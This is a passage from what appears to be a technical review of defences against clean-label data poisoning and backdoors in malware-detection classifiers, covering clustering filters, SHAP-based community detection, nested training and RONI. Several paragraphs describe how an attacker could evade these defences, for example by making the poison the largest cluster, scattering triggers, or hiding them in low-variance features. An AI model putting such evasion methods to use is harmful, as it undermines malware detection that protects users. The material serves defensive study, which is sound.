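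Besides avoiding the top-ranked features, an attacker could try to place the poison in the largest cluster, which the method accepts without testing. Severi and colleagues think this would be hard, because the attacker would have to estimate where the vendor's data are densest and still keep the trigger effective. They don't consider the simpler option of making the poison itself the largest cluster. OPTICS may divide a varied benign class into many small clusters, and if the poison forms a tighter and larger cluster than any natural group, the method will start from the poison. A vendor can guard against this by inspecting a few files from the largest cluster before the first round.

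An attacker could also scatter the poisoned samples across many clusters by giving them different triggers. Each trigger would then appear in fewer samples, so the model would associate it less strongly with the benign class. A third option is to add enough odd-looking benign files to push the poisoned clusters into the accepted 80%, but that requires altering far more of the training set.

A very small attack, such as 30 poisoned files among 300,000, might not form a cluster. Even the lowest poisoning rate tested on network traffic involved more than 100 poisons.

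### Judging samples by their effect on a model

Several other defences look at how a model responds to the data instead of where the data lie. *Make Data Reliable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses SHAP on a surrogate model to list each file's strongly benign-leaning values, counts how many of these values each pair of files shares, and divides the resulting network of files into communities. It then inserts the values that hold each community together into malware and measures how often the model's verdict changes to benign. It flags the community whose values change the most verdicts.

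This tests directly for a backdoor and applies to triggers made of common values as well as rare ones. It has two weaknesses. First, some natural combinations also make malware look benign, as the Combined trigger does on clean models, so the most suspicious community may not be poisoned. To narrow the result, Wang and colleagues look for the combination of values most concentrated in that community compared with the other files. Second, the method begins by removing low-variance features, which could hide a trigger placed in columns where nearly every file has the same value, while the deployed model still learns it.

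When several modified models classify the same samples, their outputs vary more on poisoned samples than on legitimate ones, according to *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024). Nested training relies on this instability. For clean-label poison, it should appear mainly in carriers that resemble malware. A typical benign program will still look benign after its trigger stops working, but a malware-like one may not. Malware-like carriers contribute most to the attack, so a filter that found only them could still be worthwhile. However, legitimate borderline files may also be unstable.

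*Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems* (2022) applies nested training to EMBER, which raised accuracy on triggered malware from 3.42% to 93.2%. The paper describes the technique as removing most of the poison, but the accuracy figures can't confirm that. The same trigger reduced an unpoisoned model's accuracy to 3.57%, so removing every poisoned file and retraining an ordinary model would have left accuracy near that level. Nearly all of the gain must come from something else in the method, most likely the way its ensemble of models handles benign-looking values.

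In *Detekce a mitigace otravy dat v klasifikátorech strojového učení*, a bachelor's thesis from Brno, Špác (2026) proposes L2-RONI, a filter for support vector machines on Drebin-style data. It combines a fast distance-based check with RONI ("reject on negative impact"), which rejects training samples that make the model less accurate. Špác tested it on two malware datasets, Drebin-215 and LAMDA, against two label-flipping attacks and one backdoor, and highlights its resistance to one of the label-flipping attacks, even at higher poisoning rates.

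A defence that works against flipped labels may not work against clean-label backdoors. Mislabelled samples lower accuracy on ordinary files, and RONI measures that drop. Because a clean-label backdoor leaves this accuracy almost unchanged, RONI finds no negative impact from a poisoned app unless the defender's test set already contains malware with the trigger.
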